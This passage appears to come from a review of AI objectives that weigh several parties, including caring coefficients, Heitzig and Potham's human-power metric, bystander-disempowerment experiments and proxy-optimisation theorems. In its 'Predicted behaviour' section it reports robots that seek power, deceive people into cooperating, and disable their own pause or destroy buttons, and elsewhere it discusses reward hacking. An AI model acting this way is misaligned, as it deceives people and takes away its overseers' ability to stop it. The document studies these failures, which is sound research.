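Returning the key leaves the first agent worse off by 1 and the second agent better off by 90. It is worthwhile when $90\alpha_2>1$, so the threshold for $\alpha_2$ is 1/90. Letting the second agent go first leaves the first agent worse off by a further 8 and the second agent better off by 8, so the threshold for doing that is 1.

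The first threshold depends on a number the designers chose, so its low value doesn't show that a tiny amount of care is enough in general. The second agent loses 100 if it can't finish its task. If that penalty were 10, its return without the key would be −33, the same as when the first agent brings the key back late. The first agent would then have no reason to bring the key back. It would leave with the key unless $\alpha_2$ exceeded 9/8, in which case it would let the second agent go first.

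In another experiment, the second agent enters only after the first has left. As $\alpha_2$ rises from 0 to 7, the first agent begins to return the key, and at higher values it also carries extra materials to the factory and leaves the key near the door the second agent will use. The total return is highest at a middle value of $\alpha_2$. Above that value, the first agent makes sacrifices to do work that the second agent could have done with the same effort or less.

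A high coefficient for one party can also harm another. In a third example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 each time somebody walks through. The first agent walks through if it ignores the second agent, and goes round if its coefficient for the second agent is 1. With a coefficient of 10, it also spends 50 on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path. The first agent values keeping the third agent out at 20 times the coefficient, so building the fence is worthwhile once the coefficient is somewhat above 2.5.

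### What the designer still has to supply

*Be Considerate* lists several limitations. It offers no worked-out way to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions or to compute with one. The designer might estimate the distribution by observing the environment, running simulations or asking many people, but if the estimate is wrong, the agent can do harm while its own calculations show that everyone is better off. A party whose aims resemble nothing in the distribution has no influence on what the agent does, which the next section discusses. The parties' rewards may also be on very different scales. The caring coefficients can correct for this, but only if somebody knows what to set them to.

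The extra term can also give the agent a reason never to finish. The agent receives the term only in a final state, so if the others' prospects are bad, it can avoid the penalty by carrying on. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the term would be −50. Finishing at once gives −1 − 45 = −46, but carrying on for ever gives −10. The paper proves that the problem disappears if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent has some policy that always finishes, because carrying on for ever would then give a total of minus infinity.

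An appendix replaces value functions with skills. For each skill that another party might want to use, the designer lists the states in which that party could start using it, and the agent gets credit for finishing in one of them. The designer therefore needs to know whether a party could use a skill, but not how much it wants to. In the example, five agents may later need a key to collect a package. The acting agent can leave the key in a nearby room that two of them can enter, a second room that four can enter, or a distant common area that all five can reach. It chooses the nearby room when $\alpha_2$ is 1, the second room when $\alpha_2$ is 5, and the common area when $\alpha_2$ is 25. At $\alpha_2=5$, giving two more of the five agents access is worth 40% of 5, or two extra steps.

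### Measuring one person's power

The second approach applies this idea to every goal a person might have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that rewards a robot for increasing people's power to reach a wide range of goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises this objective and derives most of its formulas from axioms. The robot forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants, because people's goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) gives another reason to treat people's control over their future as a separate objective. An AI system can influence what people intend, so it could do everything they ask and still leave them with less control.

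A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which there is a house on a certain plot. The robot needs a model of the world and a model of how each person would act if they had a given goal. It first calculates how well person $h$ could attain each goal $g$:

$$C_h^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the goal is attained in } s\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

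Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. $C$ is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. If the person is certain to reach it in two steps and $\gamma_h=0.9$, then $C=0.81$. If the world ends before the person reaches the goal, $C=0$. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that other formulas also satisfy their axioms, and they chose this one because it is the simplest.

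The person's power, in bits, combines all the possible goals:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Somebody who can choose freely among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits, so two options give 1 bit and four give 2. The exponent $\zeta$, applied to each outcome's probability, must be above 1, which favours reliable options, and the suggested value is 2. Suppose a person can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own. Each of the four outcomes is then reachable with probability one half, and the sum is $4\times 0.5^2=1$, which is 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for two certain options.

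The logarithm and the exponent $\zeta$ both follow from axioms. Discounting every goal by the same factor must not change which of two situations gives a person more power, which requires a power function. A person's power in a situation made up of two independent parts must be the sum of their power in each part, which requires a logarithm.

Because $C$ always lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the result by reporting enormous utilities. But the comparison between people still depends on which goals are listed. If the list has ten goals for owning a particular colour of car and one for being healthy, giving someone a choice of car adds ten times as much to the sum as curing them. An appendix to the 2026 paper discusses this distortion and suggests making every possible state a goal. The result then depends on how finely the world model divides up the states.

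The formula also gives a person's most important goal the same weight as any other goal on the list. If someone could reach 1,000 goals with certainty, losing one of them lowers the result by 0.0014 bits, even if it is the only one that person cares about. As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could start with no information about people's goals and gradually give more weight to the ones they seem to have, but it would then be guessing their aims again.

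### From one person to everyone

The next step combines people:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets the inequality aversion. At $\xi=1$, each person adds one divided by their effective number of options to the sum, so a person with few options contributes most. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the score is 0. If one has 0 bits and the other has 10, the sum is $1+2^{-10}$ and the score is about −0.001. The robot therefore slightly prefers two people with two options each to one person with no choice and another with 1,024 options.

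More generally, if everyone has 1 bit, no gain to $k$ other people can make up for taking one person's only choice, as long as $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$. At $\xi=1$, no gain to one other person can make up for the loss, but raising two others from two options each to more than four can. Ruling this out for gains to a million others requires a $\xi$ of about 20, which makes the score depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

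Adding a person always lowers $P$, though hardly at all if the new person is very powerful. Adding a third person with 1 bit lowers the first pair's score from 0 to −0.58. A robot that could influence births would therefore have some reason to prevent them. If the designer dropped people from the sum when they died, deaths would raise the score. Heitzig and Potham mention that population ethics will probably cause problems when the objective covers very large groups.

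The last formula combines the scores for all future steps and then all possible futures. Let $D_k=2^{-\eta P}$, where $P$ is the score $k$ steps from now, so that $D_k$ is larger when people have less power. Then

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(D_0+\gamma_r D_1+\gamma_r^2 D_2+\dots\big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's own discount factor. A higher $\eta$ gives more weight to periods when people have little power, and a higher $\rho$ makes the robot more averse to uncertainty. At $\rho=1$, the robot can calculate $L$ step by step in the usual way.

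The objective combines people before taking the expectation, as an ex post criterion does. But when $\eta=\rho=1$, the expectation applies to a plain sum over people and steps, so the designer could calculate each person's part separately. Whether the parties lose together matters only when $\eta\rho$ differs from 1. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with 1 bit or 0, and only one step counts. If exactly one of them loses, the sum over people is always 1.5. If they win or lose together, it is 1 or 2. Both averages are 1.5, so the robot is indifferent when $\eta\rho=1$. When $\eta\rho=2$, it compares the average squares, 2.25 and 2.5, and shows catastrophe aversion about power by preferring that they don't lose together.

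Fair chances still affect the objective, because $C$ is itself a probability. Suppose a permit allows its holder to build a house, and Ann and Bob each have two possible goals, a house or an empty plot like the one they have now. If Ann gets the permit outright, she has 1 bit and Bob has 0, and the sum at $\xi=1$ is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If a coin toss will decide who gets it, each has a 50% chance of being able to build. With $\zeta=2$ and negligible discounting, each person's options add up to $1+0.5^2=1.25$, and the sum over people is 2/1.25 = 1.6. A higher sum is worse, so until the toss takes place, it scores worse than giving Ann the permit. The toss would score better only if $\zeta$ were below about 1.58. Summing the parties' CVaRs also disfavored the fair coin, for a similar reason.

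An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the other order, which first gives each person a lifetime score over all steps and futures and then combines people. With $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$ and equal discount factors, this gives the same ranking as combining people first. At $\xi=2$ it favours the fair coin even apart from the effect of $C$. If the toss leaves one person with 1 bit and the other with 0 for a single step, each person's expected sum is 0.75. The total is then $2\times 0.75^2=1.125$, compared with $0.25+1=1.25$ for giving the permit to Ann, and the lower total is better. The reasons for rejecting this order are practical and don't concern fairness. Combining people first gives a measure of humanity's power at each moment, which the robot can use as an ordinary reward or as a limit on its other activities. Combining people first is also the usual order in climate economics.

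Finally, the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's score in bits. With $\beta_r=5$, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely. In a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Heitzig (2025) explained that always choosing the highest-scoring action would "guarantee" that the robot doesn't disempower humanity, but only according to its own world model and this definition of power. Choosing probabilistically is meant to limit the damage if the model or the definition is wrong.

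### Predicted behaviour

Both papers work out what such a robot would do in small examples, and many of the results are attractive. For example, the robot would offer people a manageable number of options, because its model accounts for people making more mistakes when they choose from a long menu. The best number is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta_h$ is higher for people who choose more accurately. With $\beta_h=3$ and $\zeta=2$, that is 19 options, which give the person 2.4 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for 100 options.

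The robot would also check orders before acting on them. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and $\gamma_h=0.99$, asking for confirmation once raises $C$ for the action they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice would lose more through delay than it gained by preventing errors. The robot would make binding commitments, for instance about what each of its buttons does, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. It would drive on the side of the road that people expect. It would usually divide resources equally, but not if power rises steeply enough with resources. If a share $m$ of the resources gave a person $m^2$ bits of power, then at $\xi=1$ the robot would give everything to one of two people, because that gives a lower sum (1.5) than an equal split (1.68).

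Other predictions are less welcome:

- **Power seeking:** In one example the robot opens boxes of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of them. It hands over those switches, keeps the rest because handing them over would take time, and so gains more power than the person it is helping.
- **Deception:** Two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person has a 33% chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 17% chance. The robot does best by convincing each of them that the other won't cooperate, so that both do. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for creating false beliefs of this kind.
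- **Paternalism:** A robot that values the future would not give a person with about 100 options a pill that causes a permanent coma, unless the chance of their taking it at each step were below roughly one in a million.

The robot would also resist being permanently destroyed. In the 2026 paper's example, a person has 100 effective options with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot can disable its pause and destroy buttons. Working buttons give the person extra options, but the person loses the robot's help temporarily if it is paused and permanently if it is destroyed. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, the robot leaves the pause button working if the chance that the person will want it paused at any step is below about 1 in 11. By the paper's formulas, if the chance of pausing is 1%, the robot leaves the destroy button working only if the chance of its use at any step is below about 1 in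 1,200.

The more useful the robot is, the less willing it is to be paused. If the person had only 50 options without the robot, the limit for the pause button would fall from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 100. Heitzig and Potham argue that it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase the robot's measure of human power. But people most need to switch a robot off when its measurements are wrong, and this robot uses those measurements to decide whether they can.

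### Experiments with power objectives

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid with one person behind a locked door. Every open cell was a possible goal, and the robot didn't know which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a stated task. Because the grid had only one person, the experiment didn't test how the objective divides power among people. The 2026 paper has no experiments, though some are promised in a companion paper.

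Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested a related objective with two people in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They trained assistants to maximise the empowerment of one person, the user, while a second person, the bystander, shared the same small grid. Empowerment measures how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, it left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it in place because the user never needed to go into that corner.

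Assistants that worked towards the user's own goal harmed the bystander's empowerment more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the two people's empowerment together with equal weights. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also collected significantly less reward for the user, which shows that protecting the bystander can leave the user worse off. This did not test the formula for $P$, because a plain sum has no inequality aversion. With several bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what actions each of them can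 take, which the researchers consider potentially unrealistic.

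## What happens to parties and harms left off the list

The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' experiments lost out because the assistant's objective covered only the user. Adding the bystander to the objective helped, but the researchers could only do this because they knew the bystander was there. Anyone left off a list of parties can lose out in the same way, however long the list is.

### Why no formula can protect an unlisted party

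Let $X$ be the listed parties' outcomes and $Y$ everyone else's. Each objective in this family uses some function $\Phi$ to score a policy $\pi$:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\Phi\big(\text{joint distribution of } X \text{ under } \pi\big)$$

The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of the listed parties' outcomes. Two policies with the same joint distribution get the same score, whatever happens to $Y$. A different risk measure or a more inequality-averse welfare function changes $\Phi$, but $\Phi$ still does not depend on $Y$. Heitzig and Potham explicitly adopt this as an axiom called individualism, under which the combined score may depend only on the power of each human in the model.

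Two options rarely tie exactly for the listed parties, but a near-tie is just as dangerous for everyone else. An agent that maximises the listed parties' total will ruin a thousand unlisted people to gain one listed person a cent. Unlisted people have some protection only if harming them also makes a listed party worse off, as when a listed parent suffers because an unlisted child gets hurt.

### How risk aversion can move danger onto someone else

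Suppose A and B are on the list and C is not. Under policy 1, A and B each lose 10 if there is an accident. Under policy 2, A and B each lose 1.5 for certain, and C loses 50 if there is an accident.

| Policy | Party | No accident (90%) | Accident (10%) | Average | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | −10 | −1 | −10 |
| 1 | B | 0 | −10 | −1 | −10 |
| 1 | C (unlisted) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
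| 2 | A | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | B | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | C (unlisted) | 0 | −50 | −5 | −50 |

A risk-neutral agent compares average totals of −2 and −3 for the listed parties and picks policy 1. A cautious agent that adds up the listed parties' CVaRs over the worst 10% compares −20 and −3 and picks policy 2. With C included, the average total is −2 under policy 1 and −8 under policy 2, so the cautious agent does four times as much harm on average as the risk-neutral one. If C were on the list, the cautious agent would compare −20 and −53 and pick policy 1.

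The agent doesn't need to be very cautious for this to happen. Policy 2 scores better whenever the agent looks at less than the worst two thirds of cases. If it looks at only the worst 10%, it would have A and B each accept a sure loss of up to 10 to get rid of an expected loss of 1, and its score would be the same whether this removed the danger or transferred it to C. People who buy insurance also pay to transfer a risk, but the insurer agrees to take it and receives the payment.

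Caution can also protect C. Suppose C would lose 50 in the same accident in which A and B would lose 10 each, and a repair that leaves A and B each 1.5 worse off would prevent it. The risk-neutral agent skips the repair and the cautious agent makes it, which spares C an expected loss of 5. Risk aversion helps unlisted people when their losses come from the same accidents as listed losses, and hurts them when the agent can reduce listed losses by increasing theirs. The designer can't tell from the outcome table which of these is the case, because C isn't in it.

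### Other gaps in the table

A designer can also leave out a kind of harm to a listed party, a state of the world, or a correlation between parties' outcomes. Risk aversion is most useful when the designer includes a state in the table but assigns it too low a probability.

Leaving out a kind of harm has the same effect as leaving out a party. If the table records A's money but not A's health, a cautious agent will pay to replace A's risk of financial loss with a risk of injury.

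*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that human contracts, too, rarely specify what to do in every contingency. People fill the gaps by relying on a supporting structure outside the contract, and the paper proposes research on AI that could do the same. An agent that only maximises a score has no such structure to rely on.

CVaR allows for some error in the probabilities. Over the worst 5% of cases, it equals the lowest average outcome possible when each state can be made up to 20 times as likely. Suppose the designer puts the neighbour's risk of losing 1,000 at 0.1% when it is really 1%. The estimated expected loss is 1 instead of 10, but the CVaR is −20, which is a larger loss than the true expected loss. But if nobody thought of the accident, or the simulator can't produce it, its probability is zero and remains zero when multiplied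 by 20.

Leaving out a correlation matters more for a cautious agent than for a risk-neutral one. Suppose the designer treats the risks to the hundred neighbours in the earlier example as independent, when a single accident would kill them all. The expected number of deaths is still right, but the CVaR is 3.4 deaths instead of 20. Adding up the neighbours' separate CVaRs gives 20 without any information about correlations.

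### When everyone competes for the same resources

An agent that is indifferent to unlisted parties often won't leave them alone, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of them. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every listed one. A cost function $C$ also rises with every attribute, and a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that an attribute can be one person's well-being, so the model covers missing parties as well as missing kinds of harm.

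Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could still raise the proxy by lowering an unlisted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a listed one.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, none can go below 0, and the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality. As it shifts resources to these two, the total can rise as high as 20, with each attribute at 5. But the system continues until these two reach about 7.1 each and the others are at 0, for a total of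 14.1. A longer list raises the final total, which would be 10 with one attribute listed and 17.3 with three, but any attribute left off still ends at 0.

The second theorem concerns losses without limit. Suppose that for every $u$, the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and $U(s)\ge u$ is compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than $u$. Then the robot will eventually push utility down to any given level, provided some unlisted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the theorem to the recommendation system, but it doesn't quite fit. With squares, an attribute below 0 uses up resources too, so the robot has no reason to push it below 0.)

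Neth objects that this condition doesn't explain when proxies fail. In one of his examples, two features satisfy $2^x+2^y\le 20$, neither can fall below 0, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Starting from 3 and 3, maximising the proxy lowers the true total from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from 2 and 2, it raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, because $y$ can lose only 2. If the features are two people's well-being, though, the unlisted person's well-being still drops from 2 to 0. Neth also points out that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

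Both theorems assume that every attribute uses up shared resources. If a party's outcome doesn't compete with anyone else's, the robot gains nothing by lowering it. The model also has no uncertainty, so it can't show how risk aversion would change the result.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion because their agent partly shares the designer's real values. They prove that it puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation doesn't cover. Suppose two aspects of a task matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one aspect. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the designer's real values, it puts 80% of its effort into the covered aspect and 20% into the other, although the best split for the designer is 50–50.

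Wang and Huang also argue that coverage shrinks as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs a separate check. If every pair does, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that adds five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100. The number of affected parties may not grow as fast, but an agent with more tools can presumably affect more people.

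Even a complete list doesn't guarantee a good result. In a restaurant example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), an agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It always prefers more of either, but if it makes the wrong trade-off, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. A complete list does ensure that a strong enough optimiser ends up close to a state where nothing can improve without something else getting worse, but some of those states may be terrible. Cross and colleagues prove that proxy objectives this bad exist, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one.

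One proposal is to limit how hard an agent optimises, for instance by having it choose at random from the best few per cent of actions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports a similar idea. It proves that if an agent's capabilities are limited enough, optimising a proxy that carries little information about the true reward can still improve on the present situation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every unlisted attribute fixed. Any gain in the right proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to know what the unlisted attributes are. The second is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This isn't enough if the robot can destroy a great deal of the unlisted attributes for a tiny gain in the listed ones before the first update. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can list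 the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Small proxy gains are then real gains, as long as the person updates the list before the robot has made large changes.

For a list of parties, that means adding people as the agent makes them worse off. This works if the designer knows about everyone and can list only a few at a time, but not if nobody knows that C exists.

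### Treating the written objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, try to make an agent cautious about things its designer forgot. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the training environment, and stays uncertain about everything that training didn't test. If $w$ is a possible set of true reward weights and $\tilde w$ is the set the designer wrote, the robot's belief is

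$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the written reward, and $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that this reward produces in training. A higher $\beta$ means more trust in the designer, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adjusts for the other rewards the designer could have written.

In the paper's example, the designer trains a robot on maps of grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. The lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is then 0, so training provides no evidence about the weight on lava, which could be a large penalty. A robot that acts on the average of the possible weights might still drive through lava, so the researchers have it plan for the worst case in a sample of weights.

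In simulations where lava covered 5% of the new map, the robot reliably avoided it when it had a lava sensor. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because none of those labels fits lava.

Risk aversion helps with omitted harm here because the agent applies it to uncertainty about what the designer meant as well as about what will happen. Suppose the agent can measure C's losses, but nothing in training affected them, so they might count in full or not at all. The sum of CVaRs over the worst 10% is then −53 for policy 2 if C's losses count and −3 if they don't, while policy 1 gets −20 either way. An agent that plans for the worst case picks policy 1 and leaves C alone.

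Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe several limits. The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would stay away from an unexpected pot of gold. Its choices depend on which outcome counts as zero for each feature. The possible rewards also have to include something close to the true one, which is unlikely if, say, the robot describes terrain only by colour values.

The method also assumes that the written reward led to good behaviour in training, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps this assumption. This causes a problem when a party is left off the list. Suppose a factory agent pollutes C's water throughout training, and the designer, who never checks the water, is happy with the results. The method then treats the pollution as evidence that the designer doesn't mind it. So the method can make an agent careful about new harms, but it may reinforce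 the agent's disregard for people it already ignored in training.

### Whether people can correct the list

People can at least read a list of parties. If party C is missing, C can complain, a regulator can ask why, and the designer can add C. The same omission is much harder to spot when the designer combines all the outcomes into a single reward.

This is a good argument when the people at risk know about the agent and can speak for themselves. Future people and animals can't, and someone who breathes in a tiny share of a factory's smoke has little reason to object. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats both unequal information and wrong objectives as sources of misalignment. C faces both problems, because seeing the list doesn't help much without some idea of what the agent will do. A list of names also doesn't show how much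 each party counts.

Some omissions are deliberate. In the recommendation example, the designers leave out community well-being because it is extremely hard to measure. A complaint would make them justify that decision, but it wouldn't make well-being easier to measure.

Another argument for long lists concerns Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some supporters of soft maximin rules such as SFELLA conjecture that balancing many objectives weakens this effect, because the agent doesn't push any single measure too hard. The conjecture is plausible for measures that are on the list but inaccurate, since SFELLA reduces the gain from gaming any one of them. Inflating one measure from 10 to 1,000 gains the agent no more than raising another from 0 to 90.

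The conjecture remains untested, and it doesn't cover anything left off the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem holds for every continuous proxy that rises with each listed attribute, including SFELLA, so the robot still takes resources from the unlisted attributes however well it balances the listed ones.

### Moving the omission into the world model

The methods for unknown aims seem to avoid the problem, because they don't require the designer to know what each party wants. *Be Considerate* doesn't even require the designer to know how many other agents exist. These methods improve on a list of names because the agent protects a party nobody thought of, such as C, if that party wants roughly what somebody in the assumed distribution wants.

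But the invariance argument still applies, with value functions in place of parties. If two final states are equally good under every value function in the distribution, the agent has no preference about which one C ends up in. Even the worst-case version covers only value functions with a probability above zero. Every value function also depends only on the states in the agent's model, so if the model doesn't record air quality, no value function can penalise smoke.

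Heitzig and Potham go further, requiring the possible goals to cover every state in the model. The designer then has less need to list kinds of harm, since losing access to any of those states can reduce a person's power. But the objective still adds up scores over a given set of humans, and Heitzig and Potham expect disputes over who counts as human when that set is very large. Scoring people individually also leaves out power they have only as a group, such as a town's ability to govern itself, and Heitzig and Potham mention scoring groups as an alternative. They also warn that faults in the model's training, its level of detail or the choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave.

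These methods therefore move much of the omission from the list into the world model. Some omissions become easier to detect, because a missing variable that affects something the agent observes will cause prediction errors that somebody may notice, whereas leaving a name off a list never does. But smoke that harms only C, out of range of the agent's sensors, won't cause prediction errors either. A learned world model is also much harder for outsiders to read than a list, so C has less chance of finding the omission and complaining.

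### Checks for missing parties

A designer can estimate how an agent would treat people it doesn't know about by hiding someone the designer does know about:

1. Train one agent with the full list and another with one party removed.
2. Run both in the same test episodes and compare the removed party's average and worst outcomes.
3. Repeat this for every party and for several levels of risk aversion.

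In the example with A, B and C, removing C from the list makes no difference if the agent is risk-neutral, but raises C's expected loss from 0 to 5 if the agent looks at the worst 10% of outcomes. When a removed party's losses grow as the agent becomes more cautious, that is a sign that the agent is shifting risk to that party. Removing A makes no difference at either level of risk aversion, so the designer should look at the largest loss as well as the average across parties.

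Yang and colleagues' original experiments were in effect a test of this kind, with the bystander left off the list. But designers can remove only parties they have already thought of, and those parties may be easier to protect than the ones they forgot.

Another check is to add parties until the agent's choices stop changing. To avoid retraining the agent each time, the designer can keep a set of policies, add a row for each new party and see whether a different policy ranks first. If the designer adds 30 people one at a time, drawn at random from everyone the agent might affect, and none of them changes the top policy, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of that population would change it. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 people, again with no change.

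Adding people to the list one at a time can miss small harms to many. If the leading policy is ahead by 1 but lowers the outcome of each of 10,000 unlisted people by 0.001, adding any one of them doesn't change the choice, but together they lose 10. The designer should therefore add whole groups too. Under criteria such as the expected equally distributed equivalent, adding even someone the agent can't affect may change the ranking, so a changed choice doesn't prove that the agent was harming the new party. To check whether it was, the designer can compare the new party's own outcomes under the two policies.

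Finally, the designer can invite objections. To object, people need to see who is on the list, which harms the table records and what the agent is likely to do. Someone other than the designer should decide which objections to accept. The designer can then add a row for a person who was left out, broaden the outcome measure to cover an unrecorded injury, or add a state for an accident that nobody considered. If an objector points out that several parties could suffer together, the designer has to correct the joint probabilities.

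People also have to object in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for regular updates holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and they add that the robot must not hinder people from changing its objective. A monthly review may be enough for an agent that schedules buses, but if an agent can do permanent damage within an hour, people need the chance to object before it starts.
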